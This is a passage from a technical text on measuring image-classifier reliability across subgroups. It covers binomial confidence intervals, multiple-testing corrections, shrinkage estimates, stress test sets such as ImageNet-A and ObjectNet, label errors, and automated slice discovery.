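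In algorithmic measurement, a program looks for the subgroups. The researchers grouped the test images of each class by the network's internal features and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% of the low-error group. On limb X-rays, the two groups hardly differed in how often they showed hardware or joint disease. A person still has to look at the groups and work out what their images have in common.

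An auditor can easily overlook a subgroup with only two or three test images, even if it is medically serious. Schema completion at least puts such a subgroup on the list, if the expert has thought of it.

### Combining attributes in a face-analysis audit

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited networks that classify faces as male or female. They combined demographic attributes such as race and age with visual conditions such as lighting, image quality and glasses. Where a dataset had no labels for lighting or quality, they calculated brightness and sharpness from the pixels and sorted the images into low, medium and high. They set a minimum size to leave out combinations with too few images to measure. The results for a ResNet-50 were:

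| Dataset | Overall | Worst single visual condition | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright images) | 65.9% |
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low image quality) | 71.7% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blurry images) | 91.4% |

On UTKFace, no single visual condition had a gap close to the worst combination's 26 points. The CelebA row looks odd because the worst combination scored higher than blurry images as a whole. If the combinations had divided up all the blurry images, at least one would have scored 89.3% or less. Either blur was not among the attributes combined, or the minimum group size excluded some groups of blurry images.

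Aslam and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The exact UTKFace accuracy, 65.91%, corresponds to 29 correct answers out of 44 images, or a multiple of both numbers. If there were 44 images, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 51% to 78%.

They then retrained the network with more weight on small groups, and the lowest group accuracy rose to 74.19%. A group of 44 images can't have that accuracy, since 32 correct answers give 72.7% and 33 give 75.0%. 74.19% matches 23 correct out of 31, so it probably belongs to a different group, with an interval of 57% to 86%. Since each result comes from a single training run, this is weak evidence of an improvement.

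### Exact intervals and the rule of three

Suppose a classifier makes $X$ errors on $n$ images of a subgroup, and its true error rate on all such images is $p$. If the images are independent random draws from the subgroup, $X$ follows a binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly $j$ errors is

$$b(j;\,p)=\frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}\;p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes the usual exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

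$$\sum_{j\ge X} b(j;\,p_L)=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \sum_{j\le X} b(j;\,p_U)=\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95% confidence. If the true rate were $p_U$, a result as good as the observed one or better would have a chance of only 2.5%.

Developers often need only an upper bound on the error rate. The whole 5% can then go on that side, which replaces $\alpha/2$ with $\alpha$ in the second equation. With no errors, the equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n = 0.05$, so

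$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug trials, where it limits the risk of a side effect that no participant had, including within age and gender subgroups.

The table gives the bound for a subgroup with no errors. It also gives the size of random sample that would contain that many subgroup images on average, if the subgroup makes up 0.1% of all images:

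| Subgroup images, all correct | Upper bound on error rate | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 50,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

If a subgroup makes up 0.1% of images, a random sample of 300,000 will contain fewer than 300 subgroup images about half the time. For a 95% chance of at least 300, a developer needs a sample of about 330,000. If a classifier makes no errors on 300 subgroup images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for that subgroup is 1.0%. One error raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so even with no errors on a class, the bound is 5.8%.

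These figures assume independent images. Three hundred consecutive frames of one truck are closer to a single observation than to 300.

#### Which interval to use

Many textbooks teach the Wald interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p = X/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With no errors it has zero width, as if the classifier were certainly perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this:

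$$\frac{X+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\,\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

| Errors in 50 images | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 3.3% to 21.8% |

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), André, Heitz and colleagues tested such intervals with 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. For accuracy, the Wilson interval did best on samples of up to 25 images. The Wald interval did poorly, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. An interval 10 percentage points wide typically required about 250 images.

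Thulin calculates that the exact interval is on average about $1/n$ wider than the Wilson interval. That is 2 percentage points with 50 images and a third of a point with 300. In return, it never captures the true rate less often than promised, and some regulators require it for that reason. Its expected width $d$ is roughly

$$d \approx 2z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n},$$

which a developer can solve for $n$ when planning a test. If the error rate is about 5% and the interval should be 5 points wide, the answer is 331 images, close to the 329 from an exact calculation.

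### Why the worst of many slices misleads

A confidence interval for one subgroup's error rate assumes that the developer chose the subgroup before seeing the results. If the developer instead picks the worst of many subgroups, the measured error rate tends to be higher than the true one, because this selection favours subgroups that did badly by chance.

Suppose a test set has 100 slices of 50 images and the classifier's true accuracy is 90% in every one. A slice scores 78% or lower if it has at least 11 errors, which has a probability of 0.94%. The chance that at least one slice does so is

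$$1-(1-0.0094)^{100}\approx 0.61.$$

Even though the classifier is equally accurate on every slice, the worst slice's measured accuracy is at least 12 points below the true accuracy more than half the time.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that other common summaries of group differences have the same problem, including the gap between the best and worst group and the variance across groups. For the variance they derive the size of the error:

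$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{observed}}] = V_{\text{true}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k^2$ is the sampling variance of group $k$'s accuracy. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 had the same true accuracy of 80%. The formula gives an apparent standard deviation of about 5.7 points between groups, all of it noise. If the same test set is divided evenly into 40 languages or into 15 age groups, the classifier will tend to look more uneven across languages, even if the true differences are equal.

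Subtracting the average sampling variance corrects a single estimate, but it is not enough for a bootstrap interval, because the bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the test set and each redraw adds a second round of noise. In the simulation with equal groups, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction. When Lum and colleagues also subtracted the second round of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

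The UTKFace gap is too large for selection alone to explain. If the true accuracy in a group of 44 were 92.3%, the chance of 15 or more errors would be about 1 in 2 million. Even with 1,000 combinations to choose from, the chance that any of them did so badly would be at most 1 in 2,000. So the network is weaker on at least some combinations, though its true accuracy on this group is probably higher than 65.9%.

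### Corrections and second samples

The bound of 1 in 2,000 comes from adding up the chances for all 1,000 combinations. The Bonferroni correction uses the same reasoning. To keep the chance of any false alarm among $m$ subgroups below 5%, it tests each subgroup at a level of $0.05/m$. The Holm–Bonferroni version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference.) This version compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms as plain Bonferroni and never finds fewer real differences.

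Both methods make weak subgroups harder to detect. In the example with 100 slices, Bonferroni flags a slice only if it scores 72% or lower. If one slice had a true accuracy of 70%, the test would miss it about a third of the time.

For upper bounds, the number of images needed per subgroup with the correction grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. Showing that the error rate of one subgroup is below 1% takes 299 images without an error. Showing this for 100 subgroups at once takes 757 error-free images per subgroup, and for 10,000 subgroups it takes 1,215 per subgroup.

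A developer screening for problems may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results rather than the chance of even one false alarm. André and colleagues used it for their 3,078 tests.

The number of tests also depends on what each subgroup is compared with. Comparing every pair of subgroups requires many more tests, and therefore a much stricter correction for multiple testing. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each subgroup with the images that differ from it in every attribute, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This requires only one test per subgroup, but in this example it leaves out men under 25 and women aged 25 or over. With many attributes, few images may remain in the comparison group.

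No correction helps if the developer chooses which subgroups to test after seeing the results and then tests them on the same images. Instead, the developer can use the first test set to pick suspicious slices and then collect new images of only those slices. If only one slice is suspicious, one test is enough and needs no correction. In the example with 100 equal slices, 200 new images from the slice that appeared worst would almost certainly give an accuracy between 85% and 95%, showing that the first result was a false alarm.

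Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, used separate data in this way on Waterbirds. Mansouri applied a rule to the validation images to choose a group that the network classified accurately but whose classification might depend on the background. The chosen group was waterbirds on water, and Mansouri fixed that choice before scoring the held-out images. Accuracy on the group was 92.0% with the original backgrounds and 93.2% with other water backgrounds, but 40.6% with land backgrounds. The network would have passed an ordinary test on this subgroup, even though it relied on the water.

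### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

Some combinations are too small for any interval to be useful. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hospital records. Of 5,000 patients, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

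One way to improve such estimates is to pull each one towards the average, and to pull harder when the group is small. The empirical Bayes estimate is

$$\hat\mu_g = \bar\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,(Z_g-\bar\mu),$$

where $Z_g$ is the measured accuracy, $\bar\mu$ the average across groups, $\sigma_g^2$ the sampling variance and $\tau^2$ the estimated variance of the true accuracies. Suppose the average is 90% and the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. A measured accuracy of 78% then becomes 83% for a group of 50 images and 79% for a group of 500.

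Herlihy and colleagues also use what groups have in common. Their regression predicts a group's score from its separate attributes, with an additional adjustment for each specific combination:

$$\min_{\theta_0,\theta}\ \sum_g \frac{1}{\sigma_g^2}\big(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_g-Z_g\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\phi_g$ lists the attributes of group $g$, and the penalty $\lambda$ removes effects that the data don't support. Each group keeps its own measured score when $\lambda$ is zero, and all groups get the same estimate when $\lambda$ is very large.

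The method was tested by comparing estimates from samples of 5,000 admissions with the results for the full set of about 74,000. Regression and empirical Bayes were both much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression also gave confidence intervals up to 20% narrower that still captured the true value about as often as they should. The data were patient records, but the method needs only group scores and attributes, so it also applies to image classifiers.

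Empirical Bayes can hide rare failures. Suppose a classifier averages 90% accuracy but gets only three of six images right in one unusual combination. With the same 5-point spread as before, empirical Bayes raises the estimate for that combination from 50% to 84%, even if the classifier really does fail half the time on it. The raw counts should therefore appear next to the adjusted estimate, and a bad raw score is a reason to collect more images.

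More images may be necessary even if a test finds no difference between subgroups. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation between groups in how often a model missed patients who were later readmitted. They conclude that the samples were too small to show whether the model did equally well for every group.

### Targeted sampling

Random sampling yields, on average, one image of a 0.1% subgroup per 1,000 collected. A developer who can search by metadata, captions or location can collect images of each subgroup directly. Collecting 300 images for each of twenty such subgroups then requires labelling 6,000 images, instead of the 300,000 or more needed with random sampling.

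Sutariya and Petersen built a chest X-ray test set this way. For each of 11 labels in each of the five largest racial groups, they drew 35 positive cases at random, or all of them if there were fewer, which gave 1,757 images out of 41,168. With the same decision threshold for every group, the network mislabeled X-rays showing disease as "no finding" more often in some racial groups than in others. The AUC for that label did not differ significantly between groups, so the network ranked patients about equally well in each, but the shared threshold gave a different balance of errors from group to group.

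A targeted test set over-represents rare subgroups, so its average error rate doesn't estimate the error rate in deployment. To estimate that, the developer has to weight each subgroup's error rate by its share of the images the classifier will see in deployment.

The search method can also bias the result. If a program finds "trucks in fog" by comparing images with that phrase, it will tend to return the clearest examples, which may also be the easiest to classify. Location and weather records avoid this problem because they don't depend on what a model recognises.

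### Covering combinations when there are too many

Ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and testing each combination on 300 images would require almost 18 million images. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox lets the user limit how many attributes it combines and set a minimum group size. These limits keep the analysis manageable, but the minimum size excludes the smallest groups.

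Another option is to choose combinations so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. With four attributes of three values each there are 81 combinations, but nine are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Weather | Light | View | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day | Front | Near |
| Clear | Dusk | Side | Middle |
| Clear | Night | Rear | Far |
| Rain | Day | Side | Far |
| Rain | Dusk | Rear | Near |
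| Rain | Night | Front | Middle |
| Snow | Day | Rear | Middle |
| Snow | Dusk | Front | Far |
| Snow | Night | Side | Near |

Testing the nine rows at 300 images each takes 2,700 images, instead of 24,300 for all 81 combinations. Each pair of values, such as snow and a rear view, appears in 300 images, and each single value appears in 900. If one row has a high error rate, any of its six pairs could be responsible, so the developer needs more images that vary one attribute at a time.

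The schedule includes only a third of the possible combinations of three values. It has no images of vehicles seen from behind in snow at night, so a failure that occurs only under all three conditions together would go unnoticed. Some rows may have no real photographs, and for those a developer can try generated images.

### Attributes that nobody labelled

The main limit of slice-based testing is that it finds only failures along attributes someone thought to label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that schema completion, in which an expert lists the subclasses to label, gives no protection if the expert leaves out an important one. A complete list can also become outdated when a new treatment changes how the images look.

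The chest X-ray collection had labels for 14 diseases and none for chest drains. Splitting the test set by disease would not have shown that the network did badly on untreated patients. Splitting it by age might not have helped either, if the share of patients with drains was similar at every age.

A larger test set does not reveal an unlabelled subgroup that is spread evenly across the labelled slices. Suppose such a subgroup makes up 2% of every slice and the classifier is wrong on half of it. Each slice's error rate is then about one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be, so no slice stands out. With more images, the developer would measure these error rates more precisely but still have no reason to suspect a subgroup.

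## Test sets built from difficult images

A developer who can't name a weak subgroup in advance can still test the classifier on difficult images and look at what it gets wrong. A stress set is a test set that researchers collect or select to be harder than the ordinary one. "Let It Wag!", for example, consists of rare classes. Four other stress sets for ImageNet classifiers each represent a different approach:

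| Stress set | Source of the difficulty | Size | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | A ResNet-50 got every image wrong | 7,500 photographs | 200 |
| ObjectNet | Random rotation, viewpoint and background | 50,000 photographs | 313 |
| ImageNet-C | Added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage | 75 altered versions of 50,000 photographs | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-X | Nothing added; annotators record how each image is unusual | 50,000 test and 12,000 training photographs | 1,000 |

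### Selecting images that a network gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A in four steps:

1. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on users' own labels and tags.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted it if a network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15%.
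3. They kept at most 15 images of any one confusion, such as Persian cats mistaken for lynxes.
4. Graduate students picked clear images that showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, 81,413 photographs shrank to 8,925 after the second step and 1,452 after the third, and the students picked 80.

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet pictures of these classes right. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and the best model in the paper, a transformer called DeiT-base, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90%. Current models have caught up. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot accuracies of 85.56% for SigLIP2 and 90.24% for PE-Core-L, both trained on images and text.

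### What the filter does to later comparisons

If network $A$ did the filtering, the accuracy of another network $B$ on the selected images is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_B = 1-\frac{P(A \text{ and } B \text{ both wrong})}{P(A \text{ wrong})}.$$

Suppose three networks each misclassify 2,000 of 10,000 images. The second network also misclassifies 1,600 of the images the first got wrong, and the third misclassifies 800 of them. On a test set made only of the first network's 2,000 errors, the three score 0%, 20% and 60%, although they are equally accurate on the full 10,000.

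Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Less accurate models scored close to chance (0.5% with 200 classes). Above that point, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On stress sets built without a filter, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models reduced it slowly. Scores also rose quickly on SWAG, a filtered test of commonsense reasoning in text. The best model scored 59% at publication, compared with 85% for a human expert, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

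A filtered set also leaves out images that only a newer model gets wrong. The ResNet-50 filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, regardless of how other networks would classify them. If a 2026 model fails on a kind of dragonfly photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, ImageNet-A has no examples of it. A score of 90% therefore shows that a model has overcome most of ResNet-50's errors, but it is little evidence of what other errors the model makes.

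Developers can find errors in the model they intend to release by repeating the filtering with it. However, comparing it with other models on the resulting images would give the others an unfair advantage. An unfiltered sample from the same source avoids that problem. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), half of the images were chosen to fool a network called EfficientNet, so the paper compares people and networks separately on the other, unfiltered half.

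### Controlling viewpoint and background

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph household objects at home, and used no model to select the images. A phone app randomly assigned each worker one of four kinds of room, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and showed the rotation as a box overlaid on the camera picture. The researchers collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. Many of the rejected photographs were pictures of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object.

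ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in the shared classes. Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet images of the same classes. A ResNet-152 scored 29%, while seven people averaged around 95%.

Volkov and colleagues recently ran two much newer models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, on the 18,574 images. The models gave the same answer for 11,916 of them, and 91% of those answers matched the label. Both models were therefore right on 58% of all the images, so each model's accuracy is at least that high.

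Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the 2019 drop to the three controls. For the ResNet-152, they report gaps between the best and worst conditions of about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But they ranked the conditions separately within each class before averaging, so chance inflates the gaps. Each class has about 41 images per background. If a network's true accuracy on a class were 30% on all four backgrounds, its measured accuracy would still be about 15 points higher on the best background than on the worst, on average. For the three viewpoints, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points.

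Fine-tuning provides better evidence that the difficulty is real. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of the ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet images per class, accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 images per class, it reached only 50%. In an earlier study of 11 other datasets, eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points.

A different objection, from *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), is that the networks had to classify whole scenes, often with several objects in them, instead of the labelled object alone. Taori and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Borji, who found possible label problems but still saw a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them. Another limitation, for newer models, is that the usual score covers only the classes shared with ImageNet and so favours models that do well on those. *Perception Encoder* (2025) therefore tests on all of ObjectNet's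 313 classes.

### Altering existing images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to the ImageNet validation images. They include camera noise, motion blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression. Because some kinds are harder than others, the researchers divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

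$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

where $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at strength $s$. They multiply the ratio by 100 and average over the 15 corruptions.

At publication, a ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images. On clean images it made only 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% compared with 43.5%), so it lost much of its advantage on damaged ones. The scores for individual types of damage are more useful for finding weaknesses, and ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur.

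Adding artificial fog or snow to existing photographs takes little work and isolates the cause of an error. If a classifier recognises a truck in the original photograph but not in the foggy copy, the fog caused the failure. However, the rest of the scene doesn't change to match the weather, so a car photographed in July still stands on a dry road after snowflakes are added.

Taori and colleagues tested whether results on altered images carry over to natural ones. They first corrected for the fact that better models tend to do better everywhere. Their measure, effective robustness, is

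$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the harder one, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy that standard models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ typically reach on the harder set. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. A good result on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence about new photographs.

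Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in the test. Earlier researchers had found that training on one type of blur was not enough to make a network robust to other types, so a network trained on the test's corruptions could score well and still fail on new ones.

### Recording what makes an image hard

*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) added annotations to unaltered ImageNet images. An annotator saw each image next to three typical images of its class and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, lighting, texture and partial blocking by another object. The typical images were those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence.

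Annotators marked pose and background for around 80% of the validation images, too many for either to explain much. Idrissi and colleagues therefore used the annotators' written comments to pick one main factor per image. For each factor they calculated

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1-\mathrm{acc}(\text{factor})}{1-\mathrm{acc}(\text{overall})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. One vision transformer with an overall error rate of 16% had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, blocked objects and unusual subcategories such as rare breeds, which correspond to error rates of 32% to 34%. Across 2,200 models, the same factors tended to cause errors regardless of architecture or training method. Some remedies had side effects. For example, varying the colours of training images made networks more robust to colour and brightness but less robust to pose.

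A factor such as "texture" covers very different images, so it only narrows the search for a weak subgroup. The transformer did badly on partly blocked boats and snakes, while its errors on dogs were associated with breed differences and other objects in the picture. A developer could turn each combination of class and factor into a named subgroup and test it on new images.

Volkov and colleagues added similar annotations and corrected labels to ImageNet. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled images, was 9.8 points less accurate on 410 images of toys, drawings and other imitations than on single-label images in general. GPT-5.4 was 2.3 points less accurate, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few images.

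### Outliers and subgroups in one score

A difficult image may belong to a rare subgroup or be an outlier. ImageNet-A contains both, but it includes at most 15 images for each pair of true and predicted classes, so it underrepresents systematic errors, which repeat the same confusion. If the networks used to filter images mistook 500 Persian cats for lynxes, at most 15 of those photographs could enter the set.

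The errors that classifiers make on ImageNet-A seem to have little in common. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the dataset, and its accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%. If a few systematic errors accounted for most of the set, training on many examples of each should have helped more, although a ResNet-50 may lack the capacity to learn to correct them.

"Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, describes some patterns found by looking through tens of thousands of candidate images. Networks associated snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. These are plausible systematic errors that the overall score would not have revealed. A classifier with 90% accuracy on ImageNet-A makes 750 errors, which could be three or four in each of the 200 classes or every image in 20 average-sized classes.

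ImageNet-O, a companion set of 2,000 images, contains objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes, so a classifier should have low confidence in all its answers. The ResNet-50 separated these images from ordinary ones no better than chance.

Which model scores higher can also depend on the stress set. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, PE-Core-L beat SigLIP2 by 4.7 points on ImageNet-A but trailed it by 2.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. When they rebalanced their own training data across visual concepts, accuracy fell by 1.0 point on ImageNet-A and rose by up to half a point on three other sets.

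### Wrong labels when few errors remain

Choosing the images that a model appears to misclassify also picks out images with wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 downloaded images have a wrong label and that a network misclassifies 10% of the rest. If its predictions differ from all 200 wrong labels, the filtered set will contain 980 real errors and 200 mislabeled images. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 17%, and people have to remove them by hand.

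Volkov and colleagues estimated how many wrong labels remain in ImageNet-A. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer for 3,541 of the 7,500 images, and that answer differed from the label in 14.8% of these cases. On ImageNet images of the same classes with corrected labels, their shared answer was wrong only 2.6% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong labels in ImageNet-A, which gives an estimate of at least 433. The same method gives 436 for ObjectNet. The method assumes that two agreeing models are as reliable on a difficult test set as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for images selected because a network misclassified them, so 433 may be too high.

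Even a rough estimate of the number of wrong labels matters at current accuracies. PE-Core-L scores 90.24%, which leaves 732 apparent mistakes. If 433 labels are wrong and the model answered correctly on all of those images, about 59% of its apparent mistakes are labeling errors. The same labels hardly affected the result for a ResNet-50, which got more than 7,000 images wrong.

#### How far corrected labels move the scores

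On ImageNet itself, Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the validation images show objects from more than one class and 3.8% show none. Leaving out the latter, they scored models with the original and the corrected labels:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (answers in words) | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 (answers in words) | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
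| SigLIP2-g (zero-shot) | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| EfficientNetV2 (trained on labelled images) | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 (trained on labelled images) | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

Some of the increase comes from easier marking, because an answer now counts as correct if it matches any object labelled in the image. The correction also shrinks EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 from 18.8 to 13.7 points.

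Relabelling a test set can change which images count as correct while barely changing a model's average accuracy. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) uses new labels for the validation images of 625 classes, made in an earlier stage of the same project. EVA-02 scored 90.13% with the old labels and 90.04% with the new ones, but only 84.37% of the images counted as correct under both. It lost credit for 5.8% of the images and gained it for 5.7%, partly because the study counted any answer as correct when an image showed none of the classes. If the images that lost credit are concentrated in one subgroup, that subgroup's measured accuracy could fall sharply while the average stays the same.

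Networks trained on ImageNet probably gain less from the correction because they have learned the dataset's labelling patterns, including its mistakes. On images whose single new label contradicts the old one, EVA-02 was right 26.8% of the time and GPT-4o 38.3%.

For models that answer in words, the answer format can matter more than the labels. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% on the old labels when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 class names and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. Matching those outside answers to the closest class name raised the score to 52.7%. The model scored 62.0% when it answered freely and a program matched its answer to a class. Correcting the labels added another 8.6 points to that score.

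Even the new labels contain mistakes. Annotators rechecked images where GPT-4o's answer differed from their labels, and in about half of the single-label cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own.

Label errors also make the ImageNet-X results harder to interpret. Idrissi and colleagues found that the original labels were least accurate for the factors where the best models did worst. A high error ratio for texture may therefore be partly due to confusing images that people mislabelled.

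### Leaked images and missing hazards

ImageNet-A consists of photographs from public websites, and models like PE-Core-L train on images and text from the web. Some of the test images may therefore have been in the models' training data, perhaps with a caption that names the object. This could explain part of the rise from 2% to 90%, though the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much.

Barbu and colleagues took precautions to keep their test images out of training data. They used new photographs, their licence forbids tuning any model on them, and every published image has a one-pixel red border that users must remove before testing. The border helps people find copies in a training set, but only if they can search that set and nobody has cropped the image. They also automated the collection process so that others could repeat it regularly. Photographs taken after a model's training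 data was collected are the safest test, since the model can't have been trained on them.

A stress set tests only the hazards in its images, even if none of them have leaked and every label is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out rare classes, such as "snow leopard", and classes that are easily confused with one another. ObjectNet shows only indoor objects that people can move safely, and Barbu and colleagues dropped 52 kinds of object because too few workers would own one. Neither set contains, for example, a minivan seen from behind in snow. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that other natural changes would remain a concern even if models handled every change in their tests well.

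Small classes also limit what a classifier's success on the included hazards can show. ImageNet-A averages 37.5 images per class. If a classifier labels every image in a class of about that size correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for that class is still about 8%, and the bound applies only to images selected in the same way.

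## Searching a model's errors for subgroups nobody named

Slice discovery automatically searches a classifier's errors on ordinary held-out images, rather than on a stress set, for groups of errors with something in common. It needs no list of subgroups and no subgroup labels.

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the task by its inputs and outputs. The inputs are a trained classifier and a set of labelled images. The output is a list of slicing functions, each of which takes an image with its label and decides whether the image belongs to a particular slice. The search succeeds if every coherent subgroup on which the classifier does badly has a matching slice. Slice $v$ matches subgroup $u$ if

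$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}=1\big) > \beta,$$

where $S^{(u)}=1$ means that an image belongs to the subgroup, $\psi^{(v)}=1$ means that the slicing function selects it, and $\beta$ is a chosen threshold. The condition concerns how pure a slice is, not how complete. Ten images from a subgroup of a thousand can satisfy it.

The images must come from outside the training set, because a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, leaving few errors to search.

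### How Domino forms a slice

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, has three steps:

1. Turn each held-out image into an embedding, using a model trained on images and text. For photographs this is CLIP. For X-rays it is a similar model trained on images and radiologists' reports.
2. Sort the images into slices by embedding, true label and prediction together.
3. Find a phrase that describes each slice.

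The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the images as if they came from a fixed number of slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The fitting procedure alternates between assigning images to slices and updating the slices, so as to maximise

$$\sum_{i}\log\Big\{\sum_{j}\pi_j\;p_j(z_i)\;\big[\,p_j(y_i)\;p_j(\hat y_i)\,\big]^{\gamma}\Big\},$$

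where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. The share of images in slice $j$ is $\pi_j$, and $p_j$ is the probability of a value within that slice. So $p_j(z_i)$ measures how well the image's appearance fits the slice, and the bracket measures how well its label and prediction fit.

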